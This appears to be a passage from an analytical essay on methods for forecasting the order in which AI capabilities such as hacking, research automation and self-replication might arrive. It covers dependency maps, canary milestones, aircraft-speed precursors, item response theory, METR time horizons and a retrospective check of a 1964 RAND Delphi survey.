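The same mistake can distort forecasts of whether something will happen at all. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the steps it treated as necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It gave the invention of the algorithms a 60% chance. The paper warns that this kind of calculation misleads if it leaves out parallel paths. In an invented example, ten steps at 60% each have a combined chance of 0.6%. If every step had a second, independent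 route that was equally likely to work, each step would have an 84% chance and the whole series 17%.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes several pathways from AGI to superintelligence, including larger models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves itself. Listing these pathways doesn't show when each might succeed, and only scaling up models has a past record from which to extrapolate.

### A rough map of four capabilities

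The table below sketches how hacking, research automation and replication might depend on one another and on long-task reliability, the ability to finish long tasks nearly every time rather than half the time.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long-task reliability → full research automation | Necessary | Research projects last for weeks or months, and a system that replaces the staff has to complete them |
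| Partial → full research automation | Necessary | A system that can do all of the work can do some of it |
| Long-task reliability → replication | Necessary | Keeping copies running is a task with no end |
| Long-task reliability → hacking | Depends on the threshold | Finding one flaw can be quick, but breaking into a whole network unaided takes many steps |
| Hacking → replication | Plausible | Break-ins could provide computers, but so could money |
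| Research automation → hacking and replication | Plausible | Faster research would bring both sooner, but human researchers could also get there |

Even the necessary links need careful wording, because it is the whole system that must be reliable, not each agent. A team of AI agents could split a long project into short pieces, and a population of copies could survive even if individual copies often failed. The system may therefore manage long tasks much earlier than any single agent can.

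The map doesn't show which would come first between any two of hacking, research automation and replication. Its necessary links all run from a general ingredient to a capability, or from a lower level of a capability to a higher one. Changing the thresholds could add a few more necessary links. For example, if "replication" required a system to take over other people's computers, some hacking ability would have to come first, but that order would come from the forecaster's definition.

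The link from hacking to replication shows how much a second way to get computers can matter. Suppose replication needs long-task reliability and a supply of computers. On a map where hacking is the only way to get computers, replication can never come before hacking. Now suppose a system can also earn money to rent computers, and that reliability, hacking and earning each arrive at a random time over four years. Replication then comes before hacking one time in three.

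There is also little agreement on which combinations of capabilities would be enough to cause serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts do not know which combinations, if any, would let an AI system undermine human control. The answer would also depend on the safeguards and the setting.

### The roadmap that thirteen experts could not agree on

In 2009 a workshop tried but failed to agree on a series of milestones from the AI of the day to human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, note that it had only 13 experts, all chosen because human-level AI was their main research topic, and that they tended to recommend roadmaps that matched their own work. An industrial roadmap usually schedules work along a chosen route, but this group could not choose one. The organisers concluded that there were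 many paths to human-level AI and that it was hard to tell which was easiest.

The workshop produced seven scenarios instead of a roadmap. They included learning to play any video game, understanding what one reads, learning at school and holding down ordinary jobs. The experts arranged them on a grid based on two theories of how children develop. Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that progress in video games had cast doubt on about 44% of the map, and that language models arguably raised the total to more than half. They warned against treating these figures as a measure of AI progress. The grid also relied on the assumption that machines would develop roughly as children do, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives reasons to doubt. It suggests that AI might master calculus before it can drive, and automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes.

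Gruetzemacher and Paradice observed that nobody had drawn a true map of the paths to human-level AI, with arrows between advances, and they proposed two ways to do it. In scenario network mapping, about 20 people meet for several days and connect 30 to 50 possible developments, each of which they can break into smaller ones. A fuzzy cognitive map gives each arrow a strength and lets each advance be partly achieved, so a computer can calculate how a change in one affects the others. Fuzzy cognitive maps suit AI better than maps of all-or-nothing events because capabilities such as research automation develop gradually.

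*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2020) develops and demonstrates two new mapping methods. In Gruetzemacher's approach, forecasters date only the earliest advances, where ordinary forecasting methods have some chance of working. A computer then repeatedly draws random dates for these advances and follows the arrows to calculate when the later ones would arrive. This is the waiting-time calculation on a larger scale. It takes many experts a lot of time, and it will still give the wrong order if they leave out a route.

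### Canaries for advanced AI

In their 2020 workshop paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed using such maps for early warning. They called milestones that would unlock many others "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. In their method, experts name milestones on the way to some major event and draw arrows between them, and the milestones with the most outgoing arrows become the canaries.

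The event in their trial was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average human adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts, 14 of whom worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science. The rest came from psychology, animal cognition, neuroscience, philosophy, mathematics and engineering. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would never be able to do, and what its biggest limitations were. The experts could answer from their own experience, without having to produce a roadmap. Each limitation then became a milestone. The final list had 34 entries, including grammar, common sense, causal reasoning, mathematical reasoning and learning from small amounts of data.

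The experts' part ended there. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, although their method calls for groups of experts to do so, and they presented the result as one of many possible maps. An arrow meant that progress on one milestone made progress on the next more likely, which is much weaker than a necessity. The 2020 map produced two canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, used the same interviews and proposed three:

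- **Representations that allow variable-binding.** This means breaking an input into separate, abstract parts and attaching symbols to them, so that a system can reuse the parts elsewhere. The map places grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory after it.
- **Flexible memory.** This is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and update it. It is supposed to unlock continual learning, among other things.
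- **Positing unobservables.** This is the ability to use concepts that cannot be seen in a scene, such as number or intention. On the map it depends on concept formation and leads to causal reasoning.

The 2021 paper also outlines how the method could apply to persuasion. Researchers would ask people who run online political campaigns what technological limits still held them back. If they said that voters stopped talking to chatbots once they realised they were chatbots, language experts would map the advances needed to make chatbots more convincing. The paper suggests sentiment analysis, software that detects emotion in text, as a possible canary. This example is only illustrative, and nobody was interviewed for it.

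### How the canaries fared

The map has no dates and no tests for when a milestone has been reached, so it cannot receive a concordance score. One can still ask whether language models reached the later milestones by way of the earlier ones.

Language models now write grammatical prose in many languages and can prove new theorems, although their designers did not build in a separate mechanism for attaching symbols to things. If the first canary means such a built-in mechanism, it gave no warning, because models acquired grammar and mathematics without it. The networks may well have learned something equivalent during training, as defenders of the map could argue, since researchers have found patterns inside language models that track which description belongs to which name. But the canary would still have given no warning, because it developed in the same training runs as the abilities it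 was supposed to signal, and researchers found it by examining models that could already write.

The map's predictions about flexible memory held up somewhat better. The map connects flexible memory to five later milestones: analogical reasoning, reinterpreting old information, coping with environments where rewards come long after actions, learning from changing data, and continual learning. A standard language model's internal settings stay fixed after training. It can follow a conversation because it receives the earlier text as input, and an agent on a long project can keep notes in files. With only this kind of memory, models solve analogies, change their interpretation when a user corrects them, and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So if flexible memory means the lasting kind of learning that humans do, AI has made great progress on three of the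 five milestones without it.

The other two are the best evidence for the map. Language models in general use mostly do not build lasting skills from their own experience. Developers usually add knowledge by training a new version or by letting the model look things up. Both the supposed predecessor and the milestones meant to follow it are missing, as the map implies.

The third canary shows how a map can overlook a route to a capability. Its definition concerns things that are not visible in a scene, as if a machine would have to infer them by watching the world. Language models learned from text, in which people constantly write about numbers, intentions and causes, so they did not first have to discover from images that intentions exist. Models can now answer many questions about why things happen, although how far this counts as causal reasoning is disputed.

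Some of the limitations that the experts named in their interviews remain. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so learning from small amounts of data is still a weakness, but developers could work around it by supplying more data. The experts were right about much of what deep learning lacked, but the map was often wrong, or too vague to be right, about which capabilities those gaps would hold back. Someone who read the definitions differently could reach the opposite judgment on several of the map's links.

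Cremer and Whittlestone anticipated many of these difficulties. They warned that a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several, that new connections could change which milestones count as canaries, and that maps of very broad events are the least reliable. A wrong map could waste money and attention, and even a good one might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. They still thought an imperfect map was better than the realistic alternative of scholars relying on their own unstated guesses. They said that only tracking the method's predictions could show how accurate it was.

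They also cautioned that a canary helps only if some time passes before the next milestone, and that reaching one could set off very rapid progress. In the waiting-time example, when an advance needs two predecessors and a forecaster watches only one, the average warning is eight months. Half the time there is no warning, because the watched predecessor arrives last.

### Maps published since 2025

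More recent work has mostly refined the idea of a dependency map without producing one that covers the five risk-relevant capabilities. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", smaller skills without which a model could not do something dangerous. Because these skills are meant to be strictly necessary, they would fix part of the order, unlike the arrows on the canary map. The paper's sketch for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, is only an illustration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this area of research underdeveloped and says it is unclear whether such skills will always appear before the dangerous capability.

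Other projects attach probabilities to the arrows. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped different paths to high-level machine intelligence, along with the main disagreements about AI risk, in software that accepts probability estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks, in which the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack could depend jointly on the model's abilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. It also recommends copulas, functions that describe how strongly uncertain quantities move together without specifying which causes which. A copula could supply the correlation between two dates that is missing when they are forecast separately.

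The scenario *AI 2027* comes closer to an order forecast because it lays out a chain of milestones in research automation, but a single chain cannot show alternative routes. No known map from 2025 or 2026 connects all five capabilities and marks which links are necessary. The rough map above is therefore untested, as would be any other map drawn today.

### Does general training make the maps pointless?

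The main objection to dependency maps is that developers no longer build abilities one at a time. They train a large model on a lot of varied material, and its grammar, arithmetic, coding and knowledge of chemistry all improve together. A map that treats these as separate inventions, each dependent on the one before, describes a kind of research that has largely ended. The canaries' record supports this, since many of the 34 milestones advanced with the same few changes in scale and training.

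The waiting-time example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose each predecessor's arrival time is the sum of a delay of up to three years that all of them share and a separate delay of up to one year. The average is still two years, but an advance that needs four predecessors now arrives only 0.3 years later on average than an advance that needs one, down from 1.2 years. The simpler advance still has an 80% chance of coming first, because the shared delay postpones both advances equally.

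On these assumptions, general training shortens the gaps between capabilities but doesn't change the probability of each order. A map could then still help predict the order but lose most of its value as a warning. If the separate delays disappeared, all the capabilities would arrive at once and there would be no order to predict.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that separate delays survive in general training. It followed four families of models, with 410 million to 13 billion adjustable settings, and recorded when each model reached fixed levels of accuracy on a range of tasks. The order was similar from model to model, with a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs. If this is an ordinary rank correlation, two models would typically learn roughly four pairs of tasks in five in the same order. Tasks that combined several skills usually appeared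 after the skills they combined. The models were small by 2026 standards and the experiment covered the order within training runs, so it does not establish that hacking or research automation will follow an equally regular order over years of development.

Abilities can also appear in a regular order without one depending on another. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which must succeed, and errors are independent and go uncorrected. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. The second model needs no new ability to do this, and the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. General training could therefore improve every skill at the same pace and still produce short-task abilities well before long-task ones, because long tasks require a lower error rate per step.

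This is one reason to think that real tasks still have bottlenecks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that strong results on a reasoning test do not establish that a model can plan, use tools or carry out a plan reliably. It adds that several moderate abilities may be effective when combined in a suitable system. The second point is also a reason to doubt the maps, because if moderate abilities are enough in combination, a dangerous capability could arrive before any of its supposed predecessors has crossed its own threshold.

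Some bottlenecks also lie outside the model. Research automation needs computing power for experiments, and some experiments take a long time however clever the researcher is. Replication needs computers to run the copies. Better general training doesn't directly remove these bottlenecks, so they can ease at a different time than the model's skills improve. Developers and governments can observe and sometimes control them. Dependency maps are probably more useful for these bottlenecks than for predicting which mental ability a model will acquire next.

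## Can one capability's arrival be used to predict the next?

Precedence reasoning relies on a regular pattern, so unlike a dependency map, it doesn't require knowing why one advance needs another. Joseph Martino, who worked on technology forecasting for the US Air Force, explained in the broadcast interview *How Forecasters Forecast* that every forecast from historical data assumes either that an old pattern will repeat or that a current one will continue. A forecast of order can use a steady lag between two technologies, a tendency for weak versions of a capability to appear before strong ones, or a scale of difficulty that each new AI model moves up in the same order.

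### Combat aircraft and airliners

A precursor is a development that has regularly come before another. The standard example comes from Ralph Lenz, whose MIT thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (Lenz, 1959), was an early attempt to make forecasting rely less on intuition. Lenz compared the top speeds of American combat and commercial aircraft. According to *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand* (Garvett and Taneja, 1974), he found in 1961 that commercial aircraft had trailed combat aircraft by six years in the 1920s and eleven in the 1950s.

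To turn these lags into a forecast, suppose the first applies to 1925 and the second to 1955. The airliners of 1925 then matched the combat aircraft of 1919, and those of 1955 matched the combat aircraft of 1944. Airliners took 30 years to repeat 25 years of military progress, or 1.2 years for each one, so

airliner year = 1955 + 1.2 × (combat year − 1944)

The table shows this formula applied to the years in which American military aircraft capable of each of three speeds entered service. For comparison, it also gives the forecast with the lag fixed at eleven years.

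| Speed | Military aircraft in service | Airliner forecast, fixed lag | Airliner forecast, widening lag | First airliner in passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound | 1954 | 1965 | 1967 | 1976 |
| Twice the speed of sound | 1958 | 1969 | 1972 | 1976 |
| Three times the speed of sound | 1966 | 1977 | 1981 | None |

The forecast for twice the speed of sound was only four years early. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. But it stopped in 2003, and ordinary airliners still fly at about the speed of the jets of the 1960s. Military aircraft were first to every speed that both they and airliners reached, so the order held, but the assumption that airliners would always follow was wrong.

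Part of the reason was physical. Landrum & Brown's *Supersonic Travel* (2025) explains that drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound and becomes more manageable beyond it. Airliners therefore could not get slightly faster each year. They had to either stay below the speed of sound or go well past it, where the air heats the aircraft and the engines burn a lot of fuel.

Air forces accepted those costs because speed helps win fights, but airlines mostly wanted cheap seats. Cockburn observed in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that military and civil speeds had both doubled every decade for more than 50 years, but that economics increasingly dominated innovation and that prediction needed a new basis. Martino similarly noted that manufacturers wanted to be a little ahead of their competitors, but not so far ahead that the aircraft became too expensive.

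Two Boeing engineers, Goodmanson and Romberg, thought in *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* that supersonic aircraft would probably carry most long-haul traffic. *Market trends* argued that passengers' preferences mattered more than operating costs, since jets had replaced piston-engined airliners on most world routes in the late 1950s despite slightly higher fares. But the extra cost of supersonic flight was much larger, and its noise kept it off many routes over land. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* examined whether a second generation of supersonic airliners would justify more federal research money.

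Airliners kept improving in other ways. *Technological change and productivity growth in the air transport industry* measures an airliner's productivity by multiplying its speed by its passenger capacity. By this measure, the Boeing 747 of 1970 improved on the early jets by carrying more than twice as many people at about the same speed. A forecaster who had asked what airlines were paying for would have been more likely to choose the right measure.

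AI developers have strong reasons to turn a model's coding ability into research automation, because they would use the result themselves. They have much less reason to turn its knowledge of biology into help with weapons, and they spend money on preventing it. The lag between two commercially useful skills may therefore be a poor guide to the lag between a useful skill and a dangerous one.

Lenz could also measure the lag again with every new speed record. Forecasters of AI thresholds can't do this, because a threshold such as autonomous replication, on any one definition, is first crossed only once. They could get around this by comparing graded scores, for example by measuring how long models take to perform as well on hacking tasks as they already do on ordinary software tasks. Even then, the warning can be no longer than the lag, which was eleven years for airliners in the 1950s but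 could be a few months between two AI skills.

### Do weaker versions come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. He applied this to AGI, arguing that a slightly less capable system would still be extremely useful and so would transform the economy before AGI arrived.

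As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, Christiano expects the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years, so he expects annual growth to rise from about 3% to 19% before it reaches 100%. This forecast specifies an order and thresholds, and it would be wrong if growth went straight from its present rate to doubling in a year.

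Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated the essay at length. The main question is how useful weaker versions of a capability are. People will build and use a system with 90% of some level of ability if it is worth nearly 90% as much as the full version, and everyone else will then see the stronger one coming. If the weaker system is worth almost nothing, it may exist only in a laboratory, and the stronger version will look sudden from outside. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that researchers' views on this reflect deep habits of thought more than particular observations, which would explain why new evidence seldom changes them.

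Continuous progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI would reach every intermediate level in order, but a developer might need that whole time to put one or two safeguards in place.

Some technologies have improved in sudden jumps. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bomb of the Second World War, and no army used anything in between. An experimental reactor in Chicago had produced a weaker chain reaction in 1942, but it was secret and was not a weapon. A chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes, on average, fewer than one more to split, and grows if it causes more than one, so a small improvement near that point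 has an enormous effect.

Autonomous replication may have a similar tipping point. Suppose 100 copies of an AI system are running, and each sets up an average of 0.95 new copies before someone shuts it down. After 50 generations, about 8 copies remain. If each sets up an average of 1.05 instead, there are about 1,150. The two systems differ by roughly a tenth in their success at copying themselves, which a test of individual steps could easily miss, but only the second spreads. A weaker version of this capability might therefore appear first without giving much warning.

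### Jumps that come from the scoring

A model's test score can jump without a jump in its underlying ability. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently. A marker could give credit for each correct digit or only for a perfect answer.

| Accuracy per digit | Average score with partial credit | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
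| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score improves modestly with partial credit but more than fivefold with all-or-nothing marking. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of scoring can make steady progress look sudden in this way, and found that several apparent jumps in language models' abilities became smooth when scored differently.

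Scoring that gives partial credit can reveal progress early, but the all-or-nothing score is sometimes what matters. Getting nine digits of a ten-digit password right does not open the account. A threshold for hacking a whole network is also all-or-nothing, so AI may reach it suddenly even if every component skill improves gradually.

Differences in scoring can also lead a forecaster to conclude that one skill came before another when both tests measure the same skill. If one test gives partial credit and the other requires perfect answers, a model reaches 50% on the first when it gets half its digits right, but on the second only when it gets 93% right, so the two dates can differ.

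The historical record is also hard to judge because someone with enough freedom to choose the measure, the period and the observers can make almost any history look continuous afterwards. For example, a chart of the playing strength of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, might have looked smooth to its developers, while everyone else saw only a few matches with large improvements between them. A forecast based on continuity is therefore useful only if the forecaster specifies the measure beforehand.

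Even a forecast that does this can order only levels of the same capability. It gives a reason to expect partial research automation before full automation, but not to expect hacking before persuasion. To compare different capabilities, a forecaster needs to put them on one scale.

### A ladder that everyone climbs

The simplest such scale is the Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. Anyone who passes a hard item on this scale also passes every easier one. The table gives invented results for five models on four hacking tasks.

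| Model | Explain a known flaw | Exploit a known flaw | Find a new flaw | Break into a whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The first four models fit the scale perfectly. If one of them passed two tasks, we know which two. Model E doesn't fit, perhaps because it broke into the network with stolen passwords and so didn't need to find a new flaw. Changing one of E's results would make it fit, so there is one error in 20 results, and Guttman's measure of fit, the coefficient of reproducibility, is 95%. Guttman came to treat about 90% as the minimum for a usable scale.

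A high coefficient can still mislead. If nine models in ten pass a task, predicting that every model will pass is right 90% of the time without using a scale. The coefficient also describes existing models, while an order forecast is about models that nobody has built. If model E is the newest, its single error may be the first sign that developers have found another route.

### From a ladder to probabilities

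Real test results are rarely this tidy, so researchers use item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It gives every person or model an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. Discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises as ability moves past difficulty. If a is very large, the model passes every task with difficulty below its ability and fails every task above it, as on a Guttman scale.

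Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and faces an easy task of difficulty 1 and a hard one of difficulty 2. If a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, is 1 for both tasks, the model has a 62% chance of passing the easy task and a 38% chance of passing the hard one. When it passes only one, that is the easy task 73% of the time. If a is 4, this rises to 98%. The tasks have the same difficulty ranking in both cases, but we can be confident in using it to forecast which task a model will pass first only when a is 4.

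The order in which two capabilities appear can depend on how reliable a model has to be. For example, task A might have difficulty 2 and discrimination 0.5, and task B difficulty 2.5 and discrimination 3. A model reaches a 50% chance of success on A at an ability of 2 and on B at 2.5, so A comes first. For a 90% chance, it needs an ability of 6.4 on A but only 3.2 on B, so B comes first. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times, while a system that has to keep itself running may need to succeed nearly every time. A forecast that puts hacking and replication on one scale should therefore specify the reliability each needs.

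### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same kind of curve to combine many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It assigns each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

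This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. In the following invented example, the 2024 model links the other two.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 50% | Not tested |
| 2024 model | 90% | 20% |
| 2025 model | Not tested | 60% |

On the old test, the 2024 model's odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1, nine times the 2023 model's 1 to 1. On the new test, the 2025 model's odds are 1.5 to 1, six times the 2024 model's 0.25 to 1. If both tests have the same discrimination, the 2025 model's odds are 9 × 6, or 54, times those of the 2023 model. The 2025 model should then score about 98% on the old test, and the 2023 model about 3% on the new one.

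The index links benchmarks this way because a test can no longer separate the leading models once they all score close to 100%, and a test that every model fails can't separate them either. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning values to two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

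Benchmark difficulties are more useful than model scores for forecasting the order in which capabilities will appear. If hacking test H has a difficulty of 155 and biology test B has one of 165, a model should reach 50% on H first. But a test's difficulty can be estimated only after some model has at least partly succeeded on it. If all models score zero, the results show that the test is hard but not how hard. Models usually score zero on tests for the most dangerous thresholds, such as fully replacing a research staff, until shortly before a model reaches them.

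### What one number leaves out

A single scale works only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, and several studies have found that this is mostly true. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores between models on a set of standard benchmarks, and three factors for about 97%. *metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks and found a common factor that had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' overall score.

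Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that, after general capability, the next pattern in benchmark scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Developers' training choices are a plausible cause, and they could make the ability to hack appear before the ability to help with biology at one company and after it at another.

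The share of variation that a general factor explains also depends on which models a study includes. Suppose general ability has a variance of 9 across a mix of old and new models, and the part specific to each skill has a variance of 1. The general factor then explains 90% of the variation. Among the leading models alone, general ability might have a variance of only 1. With the skill-specific variance still at 1, the general factor would explain 50%.

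General ability contributes equally to both capabilities in a pair, so it does not affect which appears first. If the two differ in difficulty by one unit, and performance on each deviates from what general ability predicts with a standard deviation of one unit, a model of rising general ability has a 76% chance of reaching the easier one first. This holds whatever share of the variation the general factor explains. A finding that one factor explains most of performance therefore does not, by itself, justify much confidence in a forecast of order.

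### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in hours instead of on an abstract scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Researchers timed people on many of the tasks and estimated the time for others. They then had AI agents attempt the tasks and fitted a curve like the one in item response theory, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

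Within this set, the time a task took humans was a good guide to how hard it was for models. The logarithm of task length explained about 83% of the variation in the models' average success. A model with a one-hour horizon completes tasks of that length about half the time, and it can fail shorter ones. METR found that the horizon for 80% success was around a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. On a curve with that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a 15-minute task 77% of the time and a four-hour task 23% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the curve implies tasks of only about 17 seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

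People often forecast when a capability will arrive by estimating the task length it requires and extending the time-horizon trend to that length. Clymer and colleagues projected in 2025 that agents might complete software tasks of a full working week by early 2027. They cautioned that a trend measured on short tasks may not predict performance on longer ones.

The time tasks take people can also be used to predict the order in which AI will learn to do them. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes an expert 40 hours and a research project takes 400, AI should be able to do the hacking first. But these estimates depend on whose time is measured. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who regularly maintained it. A difference that large could raise the hacking estimate from 40 hours to as many as 720, which would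 put it after the research project.

Some of the five capabilities have no natural task length. Writing a persuasive message takes minutes and running an influence campaign takes months, but the campaign may consist largely of messages that separate copies of a model could write at the same time. Replication has no endpoint. Help with weapons includes laboratory work whose duration depends on living cells or chemical reactions, however skilled the person is.

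Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted results from other benchmarks into time horizons. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around an hour or more on many tests of coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, but only about two minutes on operating a computer through its screen. Most of the horizons were growing quickly, but the one for self-driving cars grew more slowly. The levels are now out of date, but the difference was large enough that it is risky to apply one horizon to every kind of task.

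Suppose capability A consists of 40-hour coding tasks and capability B of two-hour tasks that require using a screen. Measured against a single time horizon, B looks much easier because A's tasks take people 20 times as long. Now suppose the horizons are measured separately and are one hour for coding and two minutes for screen use. The coding horizon must grow 40-fold to reach A, and the screen-use horizon must grow 60-fold to reach B. If both horizons double at the same pace, A comes first.

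### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about fifteen years before neural networks made their breakthrough in recognising objects in photographs. A forecaster who assumed that AI would master skills in order of how hard people find them would have predicted object recognition before chess. The same assumption can mislead experts about manual and mathematical work.

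Moravec's explanation was that evolution had spent a very long time on perception and movement, so people do these things without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult. Language models have different strengths and weaknesses. They learn from text, so a fact that takes a student years to reach may be no harder for them than an everyday one. But they process words in chunks instead of individual letters, and for years they made mistakes counting the letters in a word, which a child can do.

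The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In help with weapons, the material a person studies for years may be easy for a model, while a few minutes of handling equipment may be hard. In persuasion, writing personal letters to 10,000 people would take one person months, but a model can write them in parallel without having to complete any long task.

How difficult humans find a task is therefore a more useful measure within a narrow field, as in METR's software tasks, than across fields. For comparing fields, it is better to estimate difficulty from models' partial successes. A developer can collect this data while models still fail a dangerous task as a whole, by testing its smaller steps separately and recording how much help the models need to finish.

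## Did earlier technology forecasts and roadmaps get the order right?

Enough time has passed to check the forecasts in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a Delphi survey that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND before they devised the cross-impact method. In the survey, 82 experts on six panels forecast developments in science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. About half of the experts worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel answered four questionnaires, and a typical round drew only about fifteen replies per panel.

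### Eleven forecasts about automation

The automation panel's experts estimated the year by which each development had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer listed 25 developments in order of the median estimate. The table keeps that order and covers eleven developments with a reasonably clear arrival date. A range in the forecast column means the median fell between the medians of two other developments whose exact dates the report gives.

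| Development | Median forecast | Arrival | Event that dates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | 1975 | Computers tracked flights at all 20 en-route control centres in the mainland US |
| Direct link from stores to banks | 1974–79 | 1974 | A Nebraska savings bank put terminals in supermarkets |
| Libraries that find and copy documents automatically | 1974–79 | 1997 | JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, opened to subscribers |
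| Automated search for legal information | 1974–79 | 1973 | Lexis, a legal database, went on sale |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | 2016 | Google Translate began using neural networks |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–79 | 1983 | Lille opened a driverless metro |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–90 | 1972 | A program in Leeds diagnosed abdominal pain more accurately than senior doctors |
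| Widespread robot services, such as housework | 1979–90 | 2002 | The Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 | ChatGPT scored about 155 on the verbal part of a standard test |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2020 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| Newspapers printed at home | 1990–2010 | 1996 | The New York Times launched its website, which readers could print |

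The eleven developments form 55 pairs, and the panel put 36 of them in the right order, a concordance of 65%. A random ordering would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this result is only weak evidence of skill.

Of the 19 mistakes, 13 involve translation, medical diagnosis or newspapers. The panel expected grammatical translation before driverless trains and household robots, but it came decades after the trains and well after the robots. Diagnosis was forecast to arrive seventh but came first, and newspapers were forecast to arrive last but came sixth. The panel was better at placing tasks such as payments and legal searches. These mostly involve storing and comparing records, which computers could already do in the 1970s.

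Several of the dates are debatable. The panel's wording covered "all aircraft", but some small planes still fly without a controller tracking them, so on a strict reading this has never happened. London's Victoria line had automatic trains from 1968, although an operator stayed in the cab. From 2015, Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car along a highway with the driver supervising. The Leeds program handled only one kind of complaint. American radio stations had already sent newspapers to home printers during trials in the late 1930s.

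| Change to the test | Pairs in the right order | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 55 | 65% |
| Count aircraft tracking as not yet achieved | 29 of 55 | 53% |
| Date automated transit to 1968 | 34 of 55 | 62% |
| Date car autopilots to 2015 | 35 of 55 | 64% |
| Drop medical diagnosis | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| Drop newspapers | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Drop both | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| Add two developments that have not happened | 58 of 77 | 75% |

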